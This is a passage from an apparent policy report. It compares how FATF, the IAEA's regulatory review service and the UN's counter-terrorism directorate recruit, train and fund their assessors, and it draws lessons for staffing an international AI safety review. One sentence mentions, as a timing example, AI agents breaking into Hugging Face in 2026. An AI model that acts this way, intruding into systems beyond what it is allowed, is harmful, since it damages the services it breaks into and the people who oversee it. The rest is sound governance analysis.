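Each assessor leads on their own subject, but FATF expects all of them to contribute to every part of the evaluation. A police officer, for example, reads the chapter on bank supervision and should object if it makes no sense. This gives each specialist's judgement some scrutiny from people who have assessed the same country, but it also means that no one can take part just to write a short section on their own subject.

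FATF can do little about an assessor who falls behind. Its president may write to the head of the delegation that nominated the assessor. This might help if the assessor's boss has been giving them too much other work, but a letter can't produce a replacement who knows the case.

### How regional bodies widen the pool

FATF evaluates only its own members, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. Most non-members among them belong to one of nine FATF-style regional bodies, each of which evaluates its own members. MONEYVAL, a regional body in Europe, covers 33 jurisdictions (Wahl 2025, *MONEYVAL*). FATF reports that the regional bodies had carried out nearly 80% of fourth-round evaluations by June 2024.

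The regional bodies can share assessors with FATF because their rules are similar. FATF's *Consolidated Processes and Procedures for Mutual Evaluations and Follow-Up* (2023) sets out the core elements that every assessment body must follow, with some flexibility in how they do so. ESAAMLG (2025), the body for eastern and southern Africa, revised its procedures to match FATF's changes. GIABA (2026), its West African counterpart, issued revised procedures for its new round in January 2026. An official who has assessed a country for one of these bodies already knows the standards and most of the process used by the others.

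Some countries belong to both FATF and a regional body, and the two can evaluate them with a mixed team. FATF and its Asia/Pacific counterpart did this for the Canadian report. Regional experts can also join FATF's own teams as guests or serve as reviewers, and FATF members have lent assessors and reviewers to regional evaluations. In the April 2022 draft, FATF proposed that assessors lent to purely regional evaluations should count towards a member's minimum contribution. This is a sensible incentive, because members would otherwise have a reason to keep their best people for the evaluations that earn them credit.

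By mid-2024, the joint training programme for the new round had qualified 209 assessors. Of these, 126 came from FATF, 68 from members of regional bodies, and 15 from the IMF and World Bank. FATF considered the programme on track to meet the whole network's needs. If each of the 126 served once, they could fill FATF's teams for two to four years, assuming their languages and specialisms matched the countries under review. The regional bodies supplied only a third of the trainees, although they do most of the evaluations. That share probably understates their supply of assessors, because they can also run their own courses.

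The regional bodies therefore add assessors as well as countries to assess. They reduce FATF's workload because they do most of the work themselves, and FATF has a little experience to spare for them. The system depends on nearly every country having officials who could become assessors with some training. Any country that tries to enforce FATF's standards needs such officials to supervise banks and to investigate and prosecute money laundering.

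### What an AI review could copy

An AI review could adopt FATF's duty to supply assessors almost unchanged for lawyers and regulators. Most states that join would have officials who can read a statute or supervise a company, even if they had never dealt with an AI developer. Two-yearly targets and a yearly update to all members would show early which of them were falling behind. FATF also requires the head of the delegation to confirm that an assessor will have time for the work, which would be even more useful in AI, where an institute may have only a few people it could send.

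The division of labour within a FATF team would also suit AI assessments. The lawyer, the regulator and the model evaluator would each lead on their own part of the regime, but all of them would be responsible for the whole report. The evaluator would therefore have to explain to the lawyer, for example, why a hundred failed attacks on a simulated network prove so little. If the evaluator couldn't do that, the assessed government probably wouldn't understand the finding either.

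Scoping could save evaluators' time. A state whose institute tests new models before release would need an evaluator on the visit. A state with no frontier developer and no testing body might instead need a team with strong legal and regulatory experience, with an evaluator only as one of the outside reviewers. An evaluator in that role could comment on several reports from home in the time it takes to assess one country in full.

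The duty to contribute would work much less well for evaluators. FATF can ask all its members for financial experts because they all have some, but only eleven jurisdictions have anything like an AI safety institute. Suppose 30 states joined an AI review and every team needed one evaluator. If all 30 could provide one, each would do so once per round. If only six could, each would have to do so five times, and Britain and the United States would end up reviewing many of the other members. Requiring an evaluator from every member would lead some governments to nominate people who had a suitable job title but lacked the skills.

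A charge based on cost would not solve this. If a review took four months of an evaluator's time, the cost would be below £50,000 even at the top salary for non-leadership staff at Britain's AI Security Institute. That is a small price for keeping an experienced evaluator at home. A state without any evaluators would pay too, because it would have no alternative. The charge would be more useful if members paid it every year and the review body spent it on training people or hiring evaluators from outside government. It would then have to cover the cost of a replacement, which could be several times a civil servant's salary, and members might refuse.

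FATF's timetable would also need to change for AI reviews. FATF assesses a country against the standards in force on the day its legal information is due, about 15 months before the Plenary discusses the report. Under that rule, an AI review that reported in June 2027 would apply the standards of 1 March 2026, four months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If states had responded by adopting a standard that required national laws to cover models in testing, the assessors could not have marked a country down for lacking such a law. FATF leaves such changes to the follow-up process, which is reasonable for rules on bank records that may last a decade. In AI, a later cut-off would be fairer to the public, though assessed states would have less time to prepare.

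The first round of AI assessments would also be harder than FATF's fifth round. FATF's assessors can skip laws that have not changed since an earlier team examined them. The first AI assessors would have no earlier reports, so they would have to examine every law and institution, at a time when experienced evaluators are scarcest.

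## IAEA: serving regulators who review other regulators

The IAEA asks national regulators to lend it senior staff for about two weeks at a time. A regulator that can't spare anyone may decline, whereas FATF obliges its members to supply assessors. The IAEA has staffed its Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) this way since 2006. By the end of 2024 the service had completed 149 missions, about eight a year, according to the IAEA's web page *IRRS home*.

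The state under review has to ask for a mission, though the IAEA can suggest that it do so. Under the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Guidelines* (2018), its government usually asks two or three years ahead. The state then assesses its own system against the IAEA's safety standards, using software with a fixed set of questions, and drafts a plan to fix the weaknesses it finds. This can take nine months or longer. The reviewers receive the results at least two months before they arrive and spend much of the mission checking them. If the material is too poor to review, the IAEA can postpone the mission as a last resort.

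Because the host does so much of the work, the reviewers need less time. A FATF assessor is committed to one country's assessment for well over a year. An IRRS reviewer reads the host's documents at home, sends in first impressions two weeks before the visit, and then spends 9 to 15 days in the country. The team starts writing its findings in the first week and gives the host a draft report in the second. The final report follows fairly soon after the visit. Japan's mission ended on 6 February 2026 and the IAEA sent its report on 6 May, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026). An AI safety institute with only a few evaluators might agree to lend one for a review like the IRRS but not for one like FATF's.

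### Who is on the team

The guidelines divide the work as follows.

| Role | Who fills it | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Team leader | A senior regulator from another state | Leads the mission, resolves disputes, approves the final report |
| Deputy team leader | Another regulator from abroad, or the IAEA coordinator on some small missions | Runs the daily team meetings and coaches the reviewers |
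| IAEA coordinator | IAEA staff | Agrees the scope with the host, recruits the team, manages money, compiles the report |
| IAEA deputy coordinator | IAEA staff | Helps reviewers apply the standards and may review a subject as well |
| Review area facilitators | IAEA staff, on large or complex missions | Advise on a field such as nuclear installations or emergencies |
| Reviewers | Mostly serving regulators from other states | Interview the host's staff, judge their assigned subjects, write the findings |
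| Administrative assistant | IAEA staff | Estimates costs, arranges logistics, keeps the master copy of the report |
| Observers | Officials of other states or of bodies such as the European Commission, if the host agrees | Learn how a mission works |

The reviewers split a country's system into modules, and a full review always covers ten of them. The first four concern the government's responsibilities, international cooperation, the regulator's responsibilities and how it manages itself. The next five cover the regulator's daily work of authorising activities, assessing applications, inspecting, enforcing and writing regulations. The tenth covers emergencies. A host can add modules on the overlap with nuclear security and on preparing for a first nuclear power plant. One expert leads each module, but reviewers work in groups, read one another's drafts and discuss every finding as a team.

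Team size depends mainly on how much there is to regulate. Counting its own staff, the IAEA suggests 12 people for a country with no nuclear power plants and few other facilities, 16 for one with fewer than five reactors, and 21 for one with more reactors or many other facilities. Leadership and administration take four places at every size, which leaves between 8 and 17 people for the modules. A very large system can need more. The team that reviewed China had 24 members, made up of 20 senior regulators from 17 countries and four IAEA staff, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reviews China's nuclear safety framework*.

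Lithuania's mission, from 18 to 29 May 2026, was closer to the lower end. Lithuania is dismantling the two reactors at its Ignalina plant, and it uses radiation sources in medicine, research and industry. The nuclear inspectorate VATESI and the health ministry's Radiation Protection Centre share oversight. Nuclear Engineering International lists 12 experts, one each from Egypt, Finland, France, Germany, Hungary, India, Ireland, Italy, Portugal, Romania, Singapore and Sweden. Two IAEA staff members joined them. The total of 14 is two below the guideline for a country with so few reactors, perhaps because Lithuania had hosted missions in 2016 and 2020. On later missions, reviewers concentrate on whatever earlier teams left open.

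The team read laws and procedures, interviewed staff of both bodies and watched inspections at three sites. According to VATESI's *Report of the IRRS mission to Lithuania published* (2026), it made five recommendations and eight suggestions, and called for closer cooperation between the two bodies. IRRS teams make a recommendation when a country falls short of an IAEA requirement, and a suggestion when they only see a way to do better. The team must therefore have found some failings, though VATESI, one of the bodies under review, reports that it found no significant non-conformities.

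IRRS reviewers visit a power plant to watch the host country's inspectors at work, and they make sure the plant's staff know they aren't there to inspect it themselves. They also prefer to interview the plant's managers without the regulator in the room, so that the managers can speak freely about it. AI assessors could do the same by watching an institute test a model and then asking the developer, in private, whether the institute's questions were any good. The IAEA accepts an observation as evidence only if the reviewer understood the context, so at least one observer would have to be a model evaluator. IRRS teams make their site visits in the first four days of a review, but a model evaluation can take weeks, so AI assessors might have to make do with the records of an earlier one.

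### How reviewers are chosen and who pays

Each national regulator gives the IAEA the names of a pool of experts. The coordinator, with the team leader and deputy, then approaches suitable people through national contact points. Their employers must agree, and sometimes their governments must formally nominate them. The IAEA consults the host about the team, partly to avoid conflicts of interest, and nobody from the host country may join.

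Reviewers need experience as regulators and a sound knowledge of the IAEA standards in their field. They must write well, work under pressure and keep an open mind about systems unlike their own. They also need good English, because every mission runs in English. The host provides interpreters and translates its main laws and documents. The IAEA can send any reviewer to any host because it has one working language, while FATF has two, but it loses good regulators whose English is weak.

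Ideally, at least half of the reviewers on a team have taken part in a mission before, and the IAEA counts officials who dealt with a visiting team in their own country as having done so. Each mission therefore produces experienced people in both the visiting team and the host country. The IAEA also runs courses for new reviewers. The first AI review would have nobody with such mission experience, but an official whose own institute had just been reviewed could join the next team, and would know which questions had been hardest to answer.

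Funding varies from mission to mission, and the coordinator has to confirm the source. The administrative assistant estimates the cost, settles the funding with the host and accepts "extra-budgetary funding", money from outside the IAEA's regular budget. Afterwards the assistant sends an invoice or returns any unspent money. This suggests that the host or a donor normally covers travel and similar expenses. Reviewers' employers presumably keep paying their salaries, as they do for FATF's assessors.

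The largest known donor is the European Union, which has supported missions to its member states through a series of agreements since 2011. EU money also helped the IAEA revise the guidelines, shorten the self-assessment questionnaires and train reviewers. If host countries had to pay for AI reviews, those with the weakest regimes would find them hardest to afford, so the reviews would need a similar donor.

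A regulator that lends someone to the IAEA also benefits, because one of the stated aims of an IRRS mission is to let reviewers see how others do the job and take the lessons home. This benefit could be even more attractive in AI, where evaluators have few settled methods and much to learn from one another. A Korean evaluator who spent two weeks with the records of Britain's AI Security Institute would probably come back better at the job. But the institutes with the most to learn have few experts to lend, while the British institute, which has the most people, might learn much less from its visits. Hosts may also prefer to keep private what a visitor would learn.

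### Why so many countries can take part

Most countries need a radiation regulator even if they have no nuclear power plant, because hospitals use X-ray machines and radiotherapy, and factories use radioactive sources to inspect welds or measure thickness. The regulator licenses this equipment, inspects it and acts when a source goes missing. Ireland, Portugal and Singapore have no nuclear power plants, yet each had an expert on the Lithuanian team. Such countries also host missions, as Jordan did in 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reviews Jordan's nuclear regulatory framework* (2026).

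The missions to Lithuania and China, together with a 2024 mission to the IAEA itself, used 42 outside experts from 30 countries. Nine of those countries had experts on two of the three teams. Zimbabwe, Qatar, Pakistan and India all supplied reviewers, and Russian and American regulators served together on the Chinese mission. Although FATF had suspended Russia, the country's nuclear regulator, Rostechnadzor, said Russia was preparing to host a full-scale mission in the last quarter of 2026. Cooperation is probably easier because an IRRS team gives advice the host has requested, whereas a bad FATF report can put a country under closer monitoring.

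An expert on hospital radiation can be useful in a country with reactors because much of a regulator's work is similar in both fields. Regulators assess applications for permission, then inspect whether applicants are keeping to the terms. The dangers also have a common scientific basis, since radiation dose and shielding matter in both radiotherapy wards and reactor halls. Judging the oversight of a power plant still takes reactor specialists, but around 30 countries operate power reactors and have regulators who deal with them every week.

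AI has a partial equivalent to the IAEA's pool of serving regulators. Officials who supervise medical devices, banks or personal data already deal with AI in many countries, because hospitals use it to read scans and banks use it to decide on loans. They know how to license, inspect and penalise, and could judge most of a national AI safety regime after some training. But their daily work would teach them little about testing whether a frontier model can attack a network or help to make a pathogen. A worldwide AI review could probably recruit lawyers and regulators as widely as the IAEA does, but its model evaluators would come from the few countries with an AI safety institute.

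The IAEA's reviewers also judge against a shared text. The main standard for IRRS missions contains 36 overarching requirements for governments and regulators, and every recommendation in a report must cite the requirement it rests on. Reviewers from Zimbabwe and the United States can therefore disagree about the evidence, but they share a definition of a failing. Without such a standard, AI assessors would tend to measure the host against their own country's practice. A British assessor might look for a public institute with early access to models, while a Californian might look for disclosure by companies. States would need to agree on a fairly detailed standard before they could use a large and varied pool of assessors well.

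### Why reviewers are still hard to find

The IAEA can draw on many countries, but it still describes assembling a competent team as "a continuous challenge" because it must recruit so many leaders and experts every year. At eight missions a year with 10 to 20 outside experts each, it has 80 to 160 places to fill. FATF needs fewer people each year but needs them for much longer. The IAEA reports that three training courses have produced 120 qualified reviewers, enough to fill roughly a year's places if each served once. The actual pool is larger because the IAEA recommends the course but does not require it. Team leaders may be the hardest to find, since they need seniority, long IRRS experience and an employer willing to do without them.

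There is little evidence on whether some countries do more than their share of the reviewing. The IAEA's last workshop on lessons from missions, held in Luxembourg in November 2018, covered better long-term planning of missions and the trouble hosts had acting on recommendations. Its published aims do not include dividing the work more fairly. Three missions are also too few to show a pattern, and a country that appears twice may simply have more regulators.

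One likely cause of the difficulty is that many regulators are short of staff. The IAEA analysed 38 missions from 2018 to 2022 and found that staffing and competence were among the areas where teams most often asked for improvements. China's regulator received the same advice, according to World Nuclear News' *Chinese regulator must keep up with nuclear expansion, says IAEA*. A regulator that can't keep up with its own inspections will struggle to release a senior inspector for a trip abroad, and AI safety institutes are in much the same position.

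European law adds a steady demand for reviewers. EU member states must undergo a peer review every ten years under the bloc's nuclear safety directive, and IRRS has become their "preferred choice", according to NucNet, a nuclear news agency. If all 27 chose IRRS and each also hosted the usual follow-up mission a few years later, they would need five to six missions a year, about two-thirds of the IAEA's average since 2006. Hungary, for example, hosted its first full mission in 2015 and a follow-up in 2018, and experts from 16 countries have since carried out a second full mission, according to Nuclear Engineering International. EU states also review one another on selected safety topics, according to the European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group's *Topical Peer Reviews*, and these reviews may need some of the same experts.

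A ten-year rule makes demand predictable, so the IAEA and national regulators can plan for it. But as NucNet describes it, the rule obliges states to undergo reviews but not to supply reviewers. An AI agreement that copied only this part would increase the number of reviews without adding any evaluators. Ten years would also be a very long interval in AI. An institute that passed a review in 2016 would have had no experience with the kind of model it now has to test.

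### How reviewers differ from safeguards inspectors

The IAEA is better known for its safeguards inspectors, who check that states keep their treaty promises not to divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. These inspectors are permanent IAEA staff who measure material, examine records and verify that facilities match their declared designs. An IRRS team leader, by contrast, opens a mission by telling the host that it is "not an inspection or audit".

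Iran shows how much more is at stake in an inspection than in a peer review. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told its Board of Governors that inspectors had returned to the country and visited many of the facilities that the military attacks of June 2025 had not affected. He added that full inspections would need more engagement, according to the Russian state news agency TASS. The G7 foreign ministers had urged Iran to restore cooperation. A country that does not invite an IRRS team breaks no treaty and is unlikely to attract foreign ministers' attention.

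Inspectors and peer reviewers need different employers. An inspector's finding could support an accusation that a state is building a bomb, and it would carry little weight if the inspector worked for that state's rival. States can still refuse a particular inspector, but those they accept answer to the IAEA. A peer reviewer benefits from working at a national regulator. Someone who has recently argued with a power company about a safety upgrade knows which of the host's procedures would hold up if a company challenged them, and permanent officials in Vienna could lose that knowledge after a few years.

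Peer reviewers would be a poor substitute for inspectors. An IRRS team comes by invitation, starts from the host's self-assessment, and leaves within about two weeks. The host can ask to exclude certain agencies or facilities, in which case the IAEA offers a mission of limited scope. If states ever agreed to limit the training of dangerous AI models, such a team would be unlikely to discover a secret project. Checking compliance would require permanent inspectors with a right of access to computing centres. Reviewing how well a government supervises its developers is closer to what IRRS does, and peer reviewers could do it if the government wanted an honest assessment.

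Governments seem to act on the advice. The IAEA analysed follow-up missions from 2018 to 2022 and found that countries had dealt with just under 85% of 669 recommendations and suggestions. The share ranged from 50% to 98% between countries. These countries had all invited a team back to check, so they were probably more diligent than average. The remaining problems often required new laws or more money and staff, which the regulator could not provide on its own.

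### When the IAEA reviewed itself

In 2024 the IAEA became the first organisation outside a national government to host an IRRS mission. It uses radiation in its own laboratories in Vienna, Seibersdorf and Monaco, and an independent regulator on its staff oversees their safety. Grossi had asked for the review the year before. The mission lasted ten days, and its team included ten senior regulators from ten countries, two IAEA staff and an observer from Austria, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time* (2024).

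The team judged the safety programme well established but made some surprisingly basic recommendations. The internal regulator still had to develop an inspection programme and finish its procedures for authorising work with radiation. The team also told the IAEA to check whether the regulator had enough people and money, and to consider formal arrangements to protect its independence. IRRS teams often raise staffing, authorisation and inspection with national governments, so the IAEA had some of the same weaknesses as the countries it reviews. To the agency's credit, these findings became public, and they may make criticism easier for other hosts to accept.

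The mission covered only radiation safety in the IAEA's own operations, not whether IRRS teams judge countries correctly. Two of the team's twelve members worked for the IAEA. An international AI review body could have a similar review if it kept confidential test records or ran models of its own. National institutes could check its security before states trusted it with their secrets. To find out whether its country reports were any good, it would need outsiders to read the drafts and question the evidence, as FATF's reviewers do.

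## CTED: permanent UN staff joined by invited specialists

The permanent staff of the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate (CTED) assess countries for the UN Security Council, and specialists from other international organisations join them for single visits. Unlike FATF and the IAEA, which borrow assessors from national governments, CTED doesn't depend on governments to lend people. But it does need organisations that already employ the right specialists, and hardly any exist for AI.

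The Security Council adopted resolution 1373 shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It obliges every state to criminalise terrorist acts, suppress their financing, stop terrorists crossing its borders and prosecute those involved. It also created the Counter-Terrorism Committee, where diplomats from the Council's members monitor how states carry out these obligations. The Council set up CTED in 2004 to do the Committee's expert work, according to Security Council Report's *Counter-Terrorism* (2025). More than 40 resolutions have followed, on subjects from aviation security to incitement. Naureen Chowdhury Fink, a former CTED staff member, explains in Global Observatory's *CTED's Mandate Renewal* that these additions are largely why CTED's country reports keep getting longer.

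### Who works there and how they got the job

CTED had 52 posts in 2022, all funded from the UN's regular budget, according to the Global Center on Cooperative Security (2022), a research organisation. The number of people who assess countries must be lower, because CTED also has an administration, a research unit and an executive director's office. Regional sections lead most of the country visits. One covers Africa, and another covers Europe, the Middle East and Central Asia.

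Job advertisements give some idea of the staff's backgrounds. In September 2025, CTED advertised for a Political Affairs Officer to work on terrorist financing. Applicants needed at least five years' experience in a field such as law, political science, international relations or financial crime, and counter-terrorism experience was desirable but not required. A post advertised in early 2024 did require counter-terrorism experience, as well as experience drafting official reports. Someone could meet either set of requirements without having inspected a port or supervised a bank. A similar advertisement for an AI review would probably attract many good policy analysts but few people who could test a model.

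The UN Charter makes competence and integrity the main criteria for hiring, but also calls for recruiting from as wide a range of countries as possible. Staff may not take instructions from any government. CTED recruits internationally even for junior posts, such as *Associate Political Affairs Officer*, an opening that closed in May 2026. The top job is more political. According to a UN call for candidates, the Secretary-General must consult the Security Council and get its approval before appointing the executive director.

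### Two days in Norway

CTED made a follow-up visit to Norway on 19 and 20 June 2025. Ahmed Seif El-Dawla, who heads the section for Europe, the Middle East and Central Asia, led a team of CTED experts. They were joined by specialists from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), which helps states with criminal law. The UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's announcement, *Counter-Terrorism Committee conducts follow-up assessment visit to Norway*, gives no headcount.

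The team met officials from 27 ministries, agencies and other bodies. Most had an obvious role in countering terrorism, such as the police, the intelligence service, prosecutors, customs and the financial supervisor. Others, including the ministries of education, culture and children, were presumably there to discuss how Norway prevents extremism. The team also met parliament's committee for intelligence oversight and held separate talks with civil society groups. It inspected security at Oslo's main airport and the Port of Oslo, and it raised the human rights and gender aspects of Norway's policies.

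If the team had met all 27 bodies one at a time over two eight-hour days, each would have had about 35 minutes, with no time left for the airport or the port. The team must have split up or seen several bodies together, and for so short a visit to make sense, it must have learned a lot about the country from documents beforehand. According to the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's *Assessments*, CTED keeps a detailed survey of each state's measures, compiled from the state's own information, international organisations and public sources.

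The visit to Italy from 16 to 20 March 2026 was longer. El-Dawla again led the team, with specialists from UNODC and Europol, the EU's police agency. The team visited Rome's Leonardo da Vinci airport and the cruise port at Civitavecchia, and checked what Italy had done about the recommendations from CTED's first visit in 2015, according to the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's *Counter-Terrorism Committee conducts follow-up assessment visit to Italy*.

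The invited specialists vary with the country. The UN Counter-Terrorism Committee reports that six organisations sent people to Somalia in February 2025. It lists five for Turkmenistan in December 2024, including the Eurasian Group, a regional body that applies FATF's standards.

| Visit | Days | Leader | Organisations that sent specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkmenistan, December 2024 | 5 | CTED's executive director | UN Office of Counter-Terrorism, UNODC, INTERPOL, Eurasian Group, UN centre for preventive diplomacy in Central Asia |
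| Somalia, February 2025 | 5 | Head of the Africa section | UN Office of Counter-Terrorism, UNODC, UN Development Programme, UN Mine Action Service, International Organization for Migration, INTERPOL |
| Norway, June 2025 | 2 | Head of the section for Europe, the Middle East and Central Asia | IMO, UNODC |
| Italy, March 2026 | 5 | Head of the section for Europe, the Middle East and Central Asia | UNODC, Europol |

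A mine specialist makes sense in Somalia, as does an EU police officer in Italy, but the specialists don't cover everything a team examines. The team in Italy went to a port without anyone from the IMO, and neither European team included anyone from the International Civil Aviation Organization, although both inspected an airport. CTED's own experts presumably handled the port and the airports, so they need to know something about every field.

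### What permanent staff are good at, and what they lack

Most FATF assessors see only one or two countries in a round, but the same official led CTED's visits to Norway and Italy, so he could notice if one country had solved a problem that the other still had. Fink credits CTED with a consistent approach to its assessments. A permanent office also keeps its files, so even if the people who visited Italy in 2015 had left by 2026, their successors could look up their recommendations.

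CTED's staff also have no government employer. An official on loan from a national AI safety institute might hesitate to criticise a country whose institute shares models or test results with their own. A UN employee would have less reason to hesitate. Funding from the UN's regular budget also supports CTED's independence. *Continuity Amid Change* (Bonnefont, Sarfati and Ipe, 2021) reports that some of the people consulted wanted states to make voluntary contributions to CTED, but most preferred the regular budget, which is limited but makes CTED less dependent on individual donors. CTED's independence still has limits, because visits need the host's consent and the Committee's diplomats adopt the reports.

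CTED gains this independence by giving up some depth of expertise. Its few dozen staff can't include a leading specialist in every subject that the resolutions cover. The invited specialists fill some of the gaps, but they too are mostly international officials. The IMO's specialist may know the rules on port security extremely well without having run security at a port for years. An IRRS team, by contrast, consists mainly of working regulators. Relying on permanent staff would be a serious weakness in AI, since evaluators who left a national institute for a UN office would probably lose their access to unreleased models.

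Permanent bodies are also slow to take on new subjects. If CTED needs a new kind of expert, it has to find room in a budget that the General Assembly approves and then advertise the post. The Global Center notes that the Assembly doesn't usually review individual posts once they exist, so old job profiles can easily outlast the need for them. The Committee's own work on technology has also been slow. In October 2022 it decided to develop guidance on terrorists' use of new technologies, which its members later divided into three parts. The part on drones came out in December 2023 and the part on financial technology in January 2025. Work on information and communication technologies had not begun by the end of November 2025. The staff are only partly to blame, because fifteen governments had to agree on each text, but an AI review under a similar committee could face similar delays.

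Permanent staff don't guarantee good follow-up, even though their institutional memory should make it easy to check whether states act on CTED's advice. Fink writes that it remains unclear how far states do so, and that CTED sometimes finishes a report long after the visit, if at all. In 2021 the Security Council asked CTED to review the effectiveness of its visits and recommendations, but four years later the review was still not public. The IAEA, which relies on borrowed reviewers, has measured how far countries act on its advice.

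### Ten visits a year for 193 states

By September 2024 CTED had made 205 visits to 119 states, or about ten a year since 2004, although the total includes 11 virtual parts of hybrid visits made during the pandemic. At that rate, CTED would need about 19 years to visit all 193 UN members, with no repeat visits.

In practice, CTED often returns to states it has already visited. In July 2021 it put its total at just over 176 visits to some 114 states. Over the next three years it added about 29 visits but only about five new states. The other 74 UN members had still never had a visit, and CTED could assess them only from documents. Follow-up visits are sensible, since states can easily ignore a recommendation that nobody checks. But even a state that CTED revisits may wait 11 years, as Italy did.

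CTED's pace is close to that of the IAEA's IRRS and of FATF itself, but FATF's regional bodies do most of its network's evaluations, and CTED has no regional counterparts. Ten visits a year would be plenty for an AI review with 30 members, since each would be visited every three years. A worldwide review would need far more visits because AI changes so quickly.

### The 2025 renewal and the budget cuts

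CTED exists only as long as the Security Council keeps renewing its mandate. The Council last renewed it on 29 December 2025, two days before it was due to expire, and left CTED's tasks unchanged. Members apparently agreed on this from the outset, although Security Council Report had written beforehand that at least one permanent member might propose changes to the language on subjects such as human rights and gender.

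Council members disagreed only about how long the new mandate should last. The United States, which drafts the Council's resolutions on counter-terrorism, wanted it to end in March 2028, while the other 14 members wanted the usual four years. The United States circulated its draft under a "silence procedure", in which a text is accepted unless a member objects by a deadline. Thirteen members objected. The compromise, resolution 2810, extends the mandate until 5 January 2029 and passed unanimously, according to Security Council Report. The UN's *Threats to international peace and security caused by terrorist acts* (2025) gives the same date in its text but "one year" in its headline, which seems to be a mistake.

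A three-year mandate can make it harder to recruit specialists. An AI evaluator with offers from several companies might hesitate to join an office that could close in 2029.

The UN is also short of money. Its revised proposal for 2026 asked for 15.1% less money and 18.8% fewer posts than the 2025 regular budget. According to IISD, a think tank that follows UN negotiations, the General Assembly adopted a budget of $3.45 billion after heated debates, including over the funding of special political missions, the category to which CTED belongs. These totals don't show how many posts CTED lost, if any. A proportional cut would have removed about ten of its 52 posts. In the months around the cuts, CTED advertised for a junior officer and a Chief of Administration, but either advertisement could have been to replace someone who had left.

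Cuts elsewhere can also hurt CTED, because its invited specialists come from other UN bodies. *Beyond Incremental Reform* (Praxl-Tabuchi, Schwartz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2026 regular budget of the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism, which sent specialists to Somalia and Turkmenistan, was cut by 15.5%. An agency that has just lost staff may be less willing to send someone abroad for a week to help another office. Borrowing specialists from international organisations means CTED doesn't have to find willing governments, but when the UN runs out of money, CTED and many of the bodies that lend it specialists run short at the same time.

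### Criticism of CTED's human rights expertise

Governments sometimes use counter-terrorism laws against journalists and political opponents. An assessor who checks only whether terrorism is a crime might therefore approve of a very harmful law. Praxl-Tabuchi and colleagues call CTED's human rights analysis "uneven in practice and heavily dependent on individual expertise". They add that assessors often consider gender and civil society separately, when both should also affect the findings on other subjects. Bonnefont and colleagues had already found in 2021 that CTED met civil society groups only with the host government's consent, so it often met none, or only those friendly to that government.

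Both reports come from the Global Center and share an author, so they are not independent of each other. However, both draw on wide consultation, which for the 2026 report included discussions with more than 100 civil society organisations, states and UN representatives.

CTED has a partial answer. The people consulted for *Beyond Incremental Reform* said that CTED's reports routinely include relevant findings by the UN's human rights bodies. In 2023 CTED published an overview of the human rights recommendations that the Committee had made after visits. A UN working group on gender heard debriefings on the visits to Somalia, Chad and Cameroon, according to UN (2025). As of June 2026, CTED was also drafting guidance on choosing independent civil society groups, protecting them from reprisals and counting its meetings with them.

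The guidance should improve the information assessors hear, but it won't train them to judge that information. CTED could invite a human rights lawyer just as it invites a maritime specialist. None of the four teams in the table included anyone from the UN's human rights office, though CTED's own experts may have covered the subject. An AI review with only one or two evaluators on its staff would have the same problem, and the quality of its findings on model testing could drop sharply when one of them left.

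### Who could lend an AI specialist

CTED names seven international organisations whose experts can join its visits. They deal with aviation, shipping, policing, migration, drugs and crime, counter-terrorism, and customs, and none is an AI body. INTERPOL might be able to lend an AI review a cybercrime specialist, and the World Health Organization could perhaps provide a biosecurity specialist to judge tests involving pathogens. Neither would be an obvious place to find someone who has tested a frontier model.

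The EU AI Office comes closest, and Europol's part in the Italian visit shows that an EU body can lend a specialist to a UN team. But the office has its own rules to enforce, and only some of its staff are technical. It would also be an awkward choice for reviewing an EU member state, because it is part of the regime being assessed.

Other international bodies work on AI but do little testing. The OECD's policy analysts or the members of the UN's scientific panel could help a team understand the evidence on AI risks, but they probably couldn't judge whether a particular cyber test was any good. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together people who could, but they work for its members' national institutes, so an AI review that borrowed them would again depend on governments to release their staff.

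## How new assessors are trained and tested

FATF trains a new assessor in about a week. That is enough because trainees already work in the field, as prosecutors, police officers or bank supervisors, and only have to learn how to assess a country. The IAEA takes about eight months to train safeguards inspectors, some of whom may have no nuclear experience. Most regulators who might join an AI review have never tested a model, so they would need far more than a week of training to judge a testing body.

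### A week with a fictional country

*出席「2024年防制洗錢金融行動組織及亞太防制洗錢組織共同評鑑員訓練會議」* (黃, 2024) describes a course that FATF ran in Hong Kong in March 2024 with the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering (APG), a regional body. 黃, a prosecutor at Taiwan's justice ministry, was one of 45 trainees.

Before travelling, every trainee had to complete an online course and a test. FATF had recently cut the course from two or three days to about half a day, and most trainees liked the simpler version. The test was short but contained trick questions. An instructor said these were meant to teach trainees to read closely, because assessors sometimes have to read FATF's methodology word by word.

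The organisers also sent out a risk assessment of a fictional country, a description of its institutions and its answers to FATF's questionnaire. In five teams, the trainees rated the country's laws against seven of the 40 Recommendations, on subjects such as the crime of money laundering, police powers and bank supervision. The instructors went through the results the next day. They told the trainees to ignore for now how well the laws worked, to demand nothing beyond the text of the Recommendations and to give reasons for each rating. They also advised assessors who are unsure of a rating to start with the lower one, because a country feels more respected if its rating rises later than if it falls. Starting low is tactful, but it also gives governments an incentive to argue for higher ratings.

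The instructors warned that a lack of cases can mislead assessors who are judging effectiveness. A country that has never prosecuted anyone for financing terrorism may have a poor system, or it may face very little risk. Someone assessing an AI safety regime would have the same difficulty with a regulator that had received no incident reports.

The mock interviews took up Wednesday afternoon and all of Thursday. Each team mixed people from different professions and questioned four instructors, who played a prosecutor, a police officer, a financial supervisor and the head of the office that analyses suspicious payments. One instructor acted defensive and refused to give more information when a question was too sharp. Another talked at length without answering. Afterwards the instructors advised the trainees to ask one question at a time, since an official who hears three can answer the easiest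 and ignore the others. They also said never to tell an official what rating to expect, because the whole team decides that. But trainees could ask which recommendation the official would like to see in the report, since some officials can't raise a problem with their own superiors.

That left Friday for writing up and presenting the findings. At a similar course in Ottawa in November 2023, 40 trainees drafted a report and defended it before a mock plenary, according to APG (2023). Their instructors came from the authorities of Canada and Macao and from the secretariats of FATF and APG.

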